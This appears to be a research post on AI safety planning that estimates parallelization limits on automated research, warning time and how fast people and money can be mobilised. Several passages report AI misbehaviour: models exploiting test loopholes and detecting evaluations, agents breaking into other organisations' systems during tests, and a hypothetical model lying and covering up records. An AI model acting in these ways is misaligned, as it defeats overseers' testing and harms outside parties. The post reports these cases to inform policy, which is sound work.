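The λ formula implies that a large enough team can finish any job in an arbitrarily short time, however low λ is. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. He imagines a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

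The error is small when a team grows from ten people to thirty, but it could become enormous if AI systems take over research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If the research workforce grew ten-thousandfold and λ were 0.75, progress would be 1,000 times faster, and ten years' work would take less than four days. But one large training run can currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked these formulas only against growth of a few percent a year, and that they may fail for very large amounts of labour.

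Trammell proposes adding what he calls *parallelization technology*, which is whatever allows researchers to divide the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. In the factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes on it at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. The useful amount of research labour is then the smaller of the labour available and the labour this technology can handle. If a field can coordinate only 5,000 researchers, the next 5,000 add nothing until someone finds a way to use them. Finding that way is itself research, with its own sequential steps.

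Experiments partly limit how much AI research can be done at the same time, because some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires advances such as faster chips. A developer cannot avoid this sequence by testing every possible version of a model at once, because even if each of its 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to test.

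The rest of the limit comes from coordination. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. So the limit could rise suddenly when AIs take over the research. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

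He describes three ways things could go after AI automates research on AI:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling doesn't matter. Progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not make it keep rising.

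Trammell doesn't claim to know which is most likely. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, we can learn little from historical data about where the ceiling is, because few fields have reached it. A low ceiling would limit a late rush of safety research, but it would also slow AI developers, which could delay the deadline.

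### What large teams of AI agents have managed so far

Trammell suggests looking for the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size grows with better coordination tools. His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, people could have found them all at the same time, but if later ones depend on earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

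*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to his experiment so far. The researchers gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which included speeding up graphics-chip code, writing formal proofs and attacking a browser. A program scored every attempt, and only the best counted.

Adding more agents that worked separately soon brought little further improvement. Twenty agents achieved 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 did, depending on the task, and fifty achieved 81–100%. This is roughly the pattern expected from repeated independent attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase in labour adds less than the last.

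Putting all the agents into one team with a shared message board didn't solve the problem. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. They also beat 100 separate agents by an average of 27% over the 12 tasks. On one task, a long mathematical proof that a computer checks, 100 separate agents reached a best score of 19 out of 100 and the ten small teams reached 55. Both arrangements used the same number of agents for the same time, so most of the difference came from how the agents were organised. Trammell calls this kind of improvement parallelization technology.

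Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents in parallel beat one on three of four tasks. They brought no gain on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which is fairly close to the problem Trammell had in mind. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the two smallest groups of agents did better than the standard group of nine on one task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites results from Anthropic on 24-hour tasks, in which scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to 100.

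*Avalon-M1* also describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, which suggests that very large groups can be useful on the right problem. The result doesn't show that the problem needed that many, because OpenAI never tried it with a single agent, and human researchers moved agents between problems and passed ideas from group to group.

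Even researchers who measure these effects can make the assumption that Trammell rejects. *AIRA_2* (2026) uses a formula to predict the performance of AI research agents from their number and the time they have. By design, the predicted score approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, even if the time is fixed and short. The formula may work well for choosing between 4 agents and 8, but it can't show whether adding agents would hit a ceiling below 100%.

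All this evidence comes from tasks that take hours or days, and Wang and colleagues could score each attempt automatically. Making 100 attempts helps much less when nobody can quickly tell which one is best, and that may be true of a good deal of alignment research.

### How Covid-19 vaccines arrived in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. New vaccines had often taken ten years or more to develop. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the previous record, took about four.

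Developers saved most of the time by overlapping stages they normally run in sequence. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, before it had finished testing whether the vaccine protected animals. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third phases of their human trials. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies to expand their factories and make doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies normally avoid this because most of the money is wasted if the vaccine fails. Governments took the risk because each month of delay cost far more.

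Some steps could not overlap or go faster. Volunteers in Moderna's main trial received two injections 28 days apart, and the US regulator then required about two months of safety data after the second injection for at least half of them. The trial therefore needed about three months however many people took part. It also could not compare the vaccine with a placebo until enough volunteers had caught Covid-19. A larger trial did shorten this wait, because 30,000 volunteers produce cases about ten times as fast as 3,000. The trial began on 27 July and the regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so these steps, together with the analysis and review, took nearly five of the eleven months.

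Operation Warp Speed also backed six main candidates at once. If each had independently had a 50% chance of working, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one worked. But all six trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed. Trying many approaches at once can replace years of trial and error only when they don't all depend on the same guess.

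The guess was a good one because of earlier research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses after the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, and by 2017 they knew how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that it provoked much less inflammation. Other researchers had spent decades developing the fatty particles that protect the RNA on its way into cells. Because the eleven months depended on all this earlier work, the same money would probably not have produced an mRNA vaccine that quickly in 2000.

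### Four decades without an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, though people often remember her as promising a finished one. The first American trial began in 1987, later than she had hoped. More than forty years after her announcement, no regulator has licensed an HIV vaccine.

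Funders spent more than $800 million a year on the search for an HIV vaccine through most of the 2010s, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure to find one. HIV is hard to vaccinate against because it changes quickly, uses sugar molecules to cover the parts that antibodies might attack, and inserts its genes into human cells soon after infection. Researchers also had no ordinary recoveries to learn from, whereas most people recover from Covid-19.

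So they had to learn from trials. A large trial in Thailand began in 2003, and its results, published in 2009, showed that the vaccine had reduced infections by 31% among about 16,000 volunteers. Researchers then adapted that vaccine for the strain common in southern Africa and began a trial there in 2016. They stopped vaccinating in 2020, after 129 people had become infected in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group. These two steps took 17 years. More money could and did pay for other trials at the same time, but it could not have produced the Thai results in 2003.

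Some of the steps that must happen in order may even be part of the vaccine itself. One current approach uses a series of different injections, each intended to move the immune system's cells a little closer to making antibodies that work against many strains. In a small trial published in 2022, the first injection produced the intended starting cells in 35 of 36 people. Researchers can prepare several possible second injections in advance, but they can't tell which one works until the first has taken effect.

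Drugs for the same virus came much sooner. US regulators approved AZT in 1987, and from 1996 combinations of drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable one for many patients. Chemists had made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, so researchers could test an existing compound instead of inventing one. In 1984, the question of whether a rush of money could "solve AIDS" had different answers for treatment and for vaccines.

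### Why the record of crash programmes is misleading

Governments tend to begin crash programmes when experts already think success is possible, so past programmes are not a fair sample of urgent problems. This makes their success rate an unreliable way to predict whether the next one will succeed.

Suppose there are 100 urgent problems and a rush would solve 30 of them. Officials classify each problem correctly 80% of the time and start programmes only for those they think a rush would solve. They will start 24 programmes that work and 14 that don't. A historian who counts these 38 programmes will find that 63% succeeded, although a rush would have solved only 30% of the original problems. The distortion is probably worse in practice, because successful programmes are more likely to be remembered.

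The bias can also run the other way. A government facing an emergency may fund a programme it expects to fail, because it has nothing better to try, and such cases lower the success rate. But nobody set the deadline for AI safety on the grounds that the science was ready, so the success rate among programmes that officials picked for their promise probably overstates AI safety's chances.

Comparing what researchers knew at the start is more useful than comparing success rates. In January 2020, vaccine developers knew which protein to target, and they soon had evidence that most patients recovered, which meant the human immune system could defeat the virus. The evidence in 1984 was much less encouraging. On the day Heckler spoke about a vaccine, she also announced a blood test that detected HIV antibodies in infected people, which was already a sign that making antibodies was not enough to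 protect them.

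## Estimating how much warning there will be

Warning time is harder to estimate than the length of a trial or the size of a workforce because it depends on when people become convinced that there is a problem. The signs may have been in the data for years before then.

### How three years' notice can leave one year of warning

First a sign has to exist, such as an unusual measurement. Then experts have to work out what it means, and enough people with power have to accept the experts' reading to act on it. Only that acceptance starts W. If L is the time from the sign to the deadline, R the time experts take to read the sign, and A the time others take to accept their reading, then

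W = L − R − A

Suppose a sign appears 36 months before the deadline. Researchers take 10 months to repeat the measurement, argue about it and publish. Ministers and company boards take another 14 months to be persuaded. That leaves the institutions that have to act with 36 − 10 − 14 = 12 months of warning, which meant a slack of −9 months in the earlier worked example.

The delay also depends on the action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to cut CFCs worldwide, until 1987. The same sign led to a fairly cheap national measure after four years and a treaty after thirteen. An estimate of W for AI therefore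 depends on who must accept the sign and what they would have to give up to act on it.

### The argument that nothing will sound the alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that acceptance would come too late, if it came at all. He began with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

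Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student was afraid of looking foolish, glanced at the others and saw that they seemed calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without losing face because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

He predicted that AI would never provide such an alarm. Before AGI itself arrived, no sign would reliably show that it was ten, five or two years away, and there would be no sign that everyone expected everyone else to believe. Even the inventors of earlier technologies had misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading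 project know less than its members and will be more surprised.

People can also interpret each success in AI in two ways. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. After the next success, a sceptic can again say that the task needed less general intelligence than people thought, and may be right.

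Yudkowsky therefore expected people waiting for better evidence to keep waiting. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute he co-founded, quoted his conclusion that people can either act despite their uncertainty or fail to act until it is too late to help much. As a test, he suggested that readers who feel too unsure to act imagine that everyone else assigned the same probabilities they do and thought it right to act on them. If acting then feels much easier, the obstacle was embarrassment rather than a lack of evidence.

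### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment makes people slow to respond to risks but thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood fire alarms. People often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks alarms work partly by waking people, and partly because a school or an employer has already decided that everyone must leave when the bell rings.

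Grace argued that groups usually become worried gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person who leaves the building makes leaving less embarrassing for the next. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way. In the case of genetic engineering, a few worried scientists persuaded others despite opposition. Grace found no single event in either case that convinced everyone at once.

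She advised building the alarm that Yudkowsky said would never appear. Researchers would choose measurable benchmarks in advance, get respected institutions to agree on what precautions to take when those were reached, and publish how far away the thresholds were. People don't look frightened when they set a policy long before an emergency, so embarrassment is less likely to deter them.

Grace admitted that the usual process of growing concern wasn't obviously good enough for AI, and suspected that the moment for coordinated action would come too late. She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether acceptance can rise with the evidence before AGI arrives. If it can, some people will start work years before others, and W will be different for each of them. Otherwise, W is close to zero for anyone waiting to feel sure.

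### What has happened since

Yudkowsky was right that no event would settle how near AGI is. ChatGPT's release in 2022 made millions of people take notice, but in 2026 experts still disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived or was many years away.

Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting what people would feel able to say. He thought it might not become acceptable to suggest that AGI was ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, told 80,000 Hours about a panel she joined in New York in 2024, made up mostly of investors and technologists. When the moderator asked whether AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030, seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. Yudkowsky could still be right about the timing if AGI comes soon.

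But the panellists' next answer supports his deeper worry. Eight of the ten said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much milder definition of AGI. They had accepted that AGI was coming only in a sense that didn't require them to act.

Institutions have behaved more as Grace expected. Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the risks of advanced AI and commissioned the report by Bengio and colleagues. More than 30 countries and international organisations now nominate expert advisers to the report. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. California and New York have passed laws that require some disclosure. All this happened while experts still disagreed about how much time was left.

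Most of these measures are a small burden compared with stopping or slowing development, and Bengio and colleagues describe risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary. Even after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, the first responses were temporary pauses and voluntary promises. W has probably started for testing and reporting, but probably not for measures that would make companies or countries lose their lead.

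### The evidence dilemma

The report by Bengio and colleagues describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers who want to act before everyone agrees. Rules made early may turn out to be useless, but if policymakers wait, the harm may happen first. The dilemma is hard to escape because AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of what those capabilities do. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

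The report's own schedule illustrates the delay. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. On the same yearly cycle, a finding published in January 2026 would not reach a full edition until early 2027, though shorter updates could mention it sooner. A year is quick for an international scientific assessment, but it is a third of the three-year lead in the example above.

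Companies have sometimes acted early. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although the tests had not shown that they would. This was a reasonable way out of the dilemma because the safeguards cost fairly little and the companies could remove them if the worry proved unfounded. The same argument is much weaker for a rule that is expensive or hard to repeal.

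Another option is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Under an "if–then" commitment, a company or government says now what it will do if a test result crosses a stated threshold. This is close to Grace's idea of a built alarm, and it mainly helps by shortening A. If the ministers and boards in the earlier example had already agreed on a threshold, and needed 2 months to confirm the result instead of 14 to debate it, W would be 36 − 10 − 2 = 24 months. The slack would then be 3 months instead of −9. But a company that sets its own threshold can later change it, and inaccurate tests make any threshold less reliable.

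### Why test scores are weak alarms

*Benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems for AI systems, are the easiest signal to collect. Their scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off near the maximum. Researchers then write a harder set, and its scores follow the same pattern.

In an early case from Yudkowsky's essay, he asked a conference panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was about Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. The best systems then scored 50–60%, and the panelist who gave that answer was confident they would not reach 80–90% within the two years. By 2019 the best systems were scoring about 90%. Few people outside the field noticed, and those inside it could reasonably conclude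 that the test had been easier than it looked.

Cotra made a similar point in her October 2025 interview about the benchmarks then in use. A perfect score on all of them would not have convinced her that a system could take over the world. She doubts that benchmark results alone will lead anyone to sound an alarm.

Test scores can overstate or understate the danger a system poses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests but are less useful for real work, which is messier. This gap would produce false alarms. They also report that models have become more often able to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

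METR intended its measure of task length to be easier to interpret. Testers give a model tasks of many lengths, timed by how long a skilled person takes, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A minister can make more sense of a result of four hours than of a score of 71% on a coding test. But the method needs tasks that the model fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

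Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive because they require writing tasks that take weeks and paying skilled people to complete them. Meanwhile the models continue to improve, so the measure would be least informative when governments needed it most. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, roughly the pace Anthropic reported in June 2026, it would go from 16 hours to 160 hours, a working month, in about 13 months.

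### Why the clearest signal comes late

Cotra thinks a convincing alarm needs real-world evidence, and that the best evidence would be a company making discoveries faster because of AI. She calls this "a very late but also very clear signal". It is clear because faster research is the danger itself rather than a proxy for it, but by the time it appears, the company's next systems will already be arriving sooner.

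How late the signal comes matters a great deal. As Wiblin summarises her view, there may be a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that people can't control. If the signal came 12 months before the deadline and people took only 3 months to read and accept it, W would be 9 months. A mobilisation that takes 9 months would leave no time for the longest chain of work, so every step in that chain would have to be finished beforehand.

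People's own impressions also give a less clear signal. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, as Cotra expected, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys of AI companies' employees.

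Measures that are both early and convincing have been difficult to find. In late 2023 Cotra, then a grantmaker, invited proposals for realistic tests of AI agents and, separately, for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and trials. She received many good applications for the tests and far fewer for the other kinds of evidence. One project from the second call is a panel of AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records, who make detailed predictions about the next six months to five years. Checking those predictions shows whose longer-term views deserve more trust, but a prediction about next year takes a year to check.

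### What Cotra wants companies to disclose

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a product. Cotra wants them to publish their highest internal scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. A company that is well ahead could keep its best system private and use it to speed up its research, and outsiders would then be judging the danger by an older model. She would accept scores at release if the company also guaranteed that its internal systems were not much more capable than its public ones.

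She also wants to know what share of a company's code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Executives like to announce how much of their code AI writes, but people still limit how fast the work can go if they check every change. A rise in the share that AI also reviews would show both that the systems were becoming more capable and that the company was handing decisions over to them.

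She also asks for data on productivity, including the results of any internal trials, and for reports of the most worrying safety incidents. She would want to know, for example, if a model in ordinary use inside the company had lied about something important and covered up the records.

Wiblin suggested that companies might object less if they gave the information only to a government agency, since agencies often handle commercial secrets. Cotra thought this would be better than nothing, but an office of ten or even fifty people might struggle to interpret the data quickly, and the most useful measures will probably change as researchers learn more. Publication would let outside scientists analyse and debate the figures. She thinks it would carry great weight with the public if a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, changed his mind after looking at the data.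 A confidential briefing to officials can't have that effect, and rumours at parties in San Francisco may reach other AI researchers but won't persuade a legislature to adopt burdensome measures.

Publication shortens both R and A in the formula, because more experts read the sign and everyone can see them doing it. Yudkowsky thought this shared knowledge would be missing.

Companies have understandable reasons to resist disclosure. Revealing rapid progress invites rivals to copy them, revealing slow progress worries investors, and safety incidents are embarrassing. Cotra considered having a third party combine the figures into an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's figures. She would start with whatever reveals the most for the least trouble rather than fight for the whole list at once.

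### What the companies publish now

Some of the information Cotra asked for has since been published. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the weaker version of her measure, because it covers who wrote the code but not who approved it.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error in their judgement could affect both the work and the score. Still, the increase is a good argument for reporting at fixed, short intervals, because a company that published the figure every February would have reported less than 1% and not updated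 it for a year.

METR's November estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress is closer to the productivity measure Cotra wanted, and it comes from an outside organisation, though it still relies partly on employees' reports.

### Putting a range on the warning

METR's estimate was about twice the historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that uncertainty greatly affects W. Suppose a sign appears when AI is 36 months from the deadline at the historical rate of progress. If progress is twice as fast, the deadline is only 18 months away. The table gives the remaining warning for each of METR's figures if experts and decision-makers take a combined 24 months to read and accept the sign, and if they take 12.

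| Rate of progress | Time from sign to deadline | Warning if reading and acceptance take 24 months | Warning if they take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1.3 times | 28 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | None | 6 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | None | None |

The earlier example needed 21 months of warning, 9 for mobilisation and 12 for the chain of steps. Only one of the eight combinations provides that much. The 36 months and the delays are invented. The table also assumes a constant rate, though AI may keep speeding up research, which would shorten the warning. But dramatic progress might persuade people faster. Governments that had paid little attention to a new virus in January 2020 were closing schools by March.

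A planner can make the same kind of table for real work, using past cases to estimate how long the relevant people take to accept a burdensome measure. The planner also needs a separate probability for getting no warning at all. Yudkowsky gave substantial weight to the possibility of a secret project that shows outsiders little until it succeeds, as the atomic bomb project did. The middle of the range is a poor basis for planning a critical safeguard, as it is with the deadline.

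Gradual progress in AI makes warning signs likely, but it doesn't ensure that anyone with power will accept them in time. It can even make the signs harder to accept, because each step looks much like the one before. Cotra has met people who think AGI arrived a year or two ago and, because daily life has hardly changed, conclude that it was never a big deal.

Steady growth can also look slow until late. If an ability doubles every four months, it is at one-eighth of a dangerous level a year before reaching it, and at one-sixty-fourth two years before. An official who looked at the measurements two years ahead would see a smooth curve and a system far below the dangerous level.

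## Estimating how fast people, money and rules can be moved

The worked examples so far have used a single mobilisation lag, M, of 9 months for everything a problem needs. In practice a donor can send money within a week, a biologist may need a year to become useful in a new subject, and a parliament may take three years to pass a law. A planner therefore needs a separate M for each resource, including one for a company's own staff and computers, because the company can move them without asking anyone.

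### How quickly money arrives

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped set up Fast Grants, a fund that promised scientists working on Covid-19 a decision within 48 hours. It used a short form and a small panel of reviewers, and gave out more than $50 million. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, normally takes seven to ten months from the application deadline to the start of a grant.

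Government money for AI safety has moved at about NIH's usual speed. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a fund for alignment research in July 2025 and announced its first grants, to 60 projects, the following February.

Money can also arrive faster than a field can use it. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Universities had hired people and built laboratories expecting more growth, so more scientists were soon competing for a flat budget. About a third of applications succeeded in 2000 but only about a fifth in 2006, and young researchers without a grant of their own suffered most. A funder planning a rush should therefore decide in advance how to pay people afterward.

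A promise of resources doesn't end M either. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. OpenAI had disbanded the team by May 2024, when *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share.

### What it costs to make a scientist change subject

Most of the scientists who could help in an emergency are already working on something else. The economist Kyle Myers measured what it takes to get scientists to change topics by studying NIH competitions that set aside money for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or children's brain tumours. He compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier publications, then looked at who applied. His model also accounted for bigger prizes attracting more rivals, which discourages some scientists from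 applying. Without that correction, he would have underestimated how strongly scientists respond to money.

Scientists still weren't very interested. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, a shift that is common in his data. The competitions offered only $2–3 million each, and none of NIH's common grants comes close to $4 million. An earlier version of the abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a smaller shift, of one standard deviation, would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), give the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10% more money buys a change of direction of about 1%.

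Similarity between the new topic and a scientist's earlier work mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity raised a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. A funder in a hurry should therefore look first for scientists who already do similar work.

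Targeted grants may still be worthwhile. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than cover the extra cost. He also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had less chance of a grant because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what NIH had asked for. In his 2019 article the effect fades after four to five years, while in his 2023 slides he calls the changes persistent, but this difference hardly matters for a rush of two or three years.

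The estimates are prices and M is a length of time, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they do give an idea of the scale. Persuading 300 heads of laboratories to shift by 30% would cost about $1.2 billion at Myers's price. Part of that would pay for useful research rather than persuasion. Computer scientists may also be easier to move than biologists, who depend on specialised equipment and years of narrow training.

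### The pivot penalty

Scientists who change subject tend to produce less influential work, at least at first. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured this in a 2025 *Nature* study of about 26 million papers and more than a million patents. They compared the journals each new paper cited with those its authors had cited over the previous three years, on a scale from 0 (the same mixture) to 1 (no overlap).

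They then checked whether each paper reached the top 5% for citations in its field and year. In 2020, 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work did, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. At those rates, a field that relied on complete newcomers would need about 3.4 times as many papers to get the same number of highly cited ones. Hill, Yin and colleagues call this gap the *pivot penalty*. It appeared in nearly every field, among both junior and senior researchers, and had grown over five decades.

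Researchers who change subject may do worse because they were already struggling in the old one. The study partly addresses this by looking at events, including the pandemic, that pushed researchers out of a subject or pulled them into a new one, and it still found the penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the working paper, praises the data but says the study under-explored the benefits of pivoting. It also suggests other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

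Timing seems the most important of these for estimating M. If a newcomer's first paper is weak and the fourth is good, the penalty is mostly a delay, and the planner should add a year or so to M. If the work stays weak, the planner should count each newcomer as less than one researcher in the volume part of the test. Citations also depend on how many people read the work, so they may understate the contribution of an engineer who finds one serious flaw in a safeguard but has few readers.

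### How research turned to Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best measurement of how fast scientists can move to a new topic when everyone sees the need. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that by May 2020, four months after the virus's genetic sequence was released, about 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about Covid-19. John Ioannidis and colleagues counted about 720,000 people who had authored a paper on it by August 2021. They came from all 174 scientific specialities in the count, and half had published at least five full papers in their careers, so many were experienced researchers.

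The quality of Covid-19 research suffered. Richard Jung and colleagues compared 686 clinical articles on Covid-19 with earlier articles from the same journals. Journals accepted the Covid-19 articles after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 for the earlier ones, and the Covid-19 articles scored lower on methodological quality for every type of study. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, of the US drug regulator, looked at nearly 2,900 groups of patients in trials of Covid-19 treatments. Only about 5% belonged to trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Thousands of doctors had mobilised within weeks, but most had started their own trials, which were too small to settle much.

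Britain's RECOVERY trial avoided this by putting patients from hospitals across the country into one study. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients who needed oxygen. The trial could start quickly because Britain already had research nurses in its hospitals and a national health service that could ask them all to work on it. Few countries could have hired and trained such a network of nurses in March.

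For scientists, M can therefore be as short as two to four months if it ends when they start publishing. It is longer if it ends when they produce reliable results, unless somebody has organised them beforehand.

### How fast the AI safety field can grow

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 were technical. Comparing the two gives growth of 40% a year, but figures for earlier years were also revised upwards in the 2025 count, so the real growth was slower. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a volunteer-style wiki that collects such figures, puts growth since 2020 at 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. It puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, so moving those 300 heads of laboratories at Myers's price would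 cost about ten years of funding at that level.

Growing at 21% a year, the technical field doubles in a little under four years and would take about 12 years to go from 600 people to 6,000. A planner who expects the deadline around 2030 can't assume that ordinary growth will produce a large field by then.

Training a newcomer doesn't take long in itself. ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs, runs courses of about a month. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, advertised a twelve-week programme for summer 2026. Applications closed in January and the programme ended in August, more than seven months later. Many participants then stay on for another six months or longer to finish their research. People who do a doctorate first spend about five years on it.

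EA Crux Project estimates that these programmes spend $5,000 to $40,000 for each person who changes career. Myers's figure of $4 million is much higher, but it measures the cost of diverting established scientists who would rather continue their current work, while these programmes mostly recruit young people who already want to move. AI safety can attract beginners for very little money, but it still has to find experienced people to supervise them.

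That is where growth tends to get stuck. MATS planned to have 120 participants and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 participants for each mentor. Suppose that a quarter of the field's researchers act as mentors at that ratio twice a year, and that 37% of participants stay in the field, the share that EA Crux Project reports for people who took an introductory course in 2022. The field then grows by

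0.25 × 2.4 × 0.37 ≈ 22% a year

This is close to the field's actual growth, though the quarter is a guess. More money for stipends wouldn't change any of the three numbers much. Doubling the share who mentor would raise growth to 44%, but the mentors would have less time for their own research, which the newcomers are supposed to speed up.

Managers are scarce too. EA Crux Project describes the training system as too focused on producing researchers, which leaves organisations short of people who can run teams, handle money and hire. A group can do without a manager when it has five people, but not when it has fifty. Computing power is the other limit, because new researchers can't run large experiments without enough of it. Universities and charities have to buy it or ask for it, while an AI company can move it between teams in an afternoon if its executives agree.

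### What the AI companies did in summer 2026

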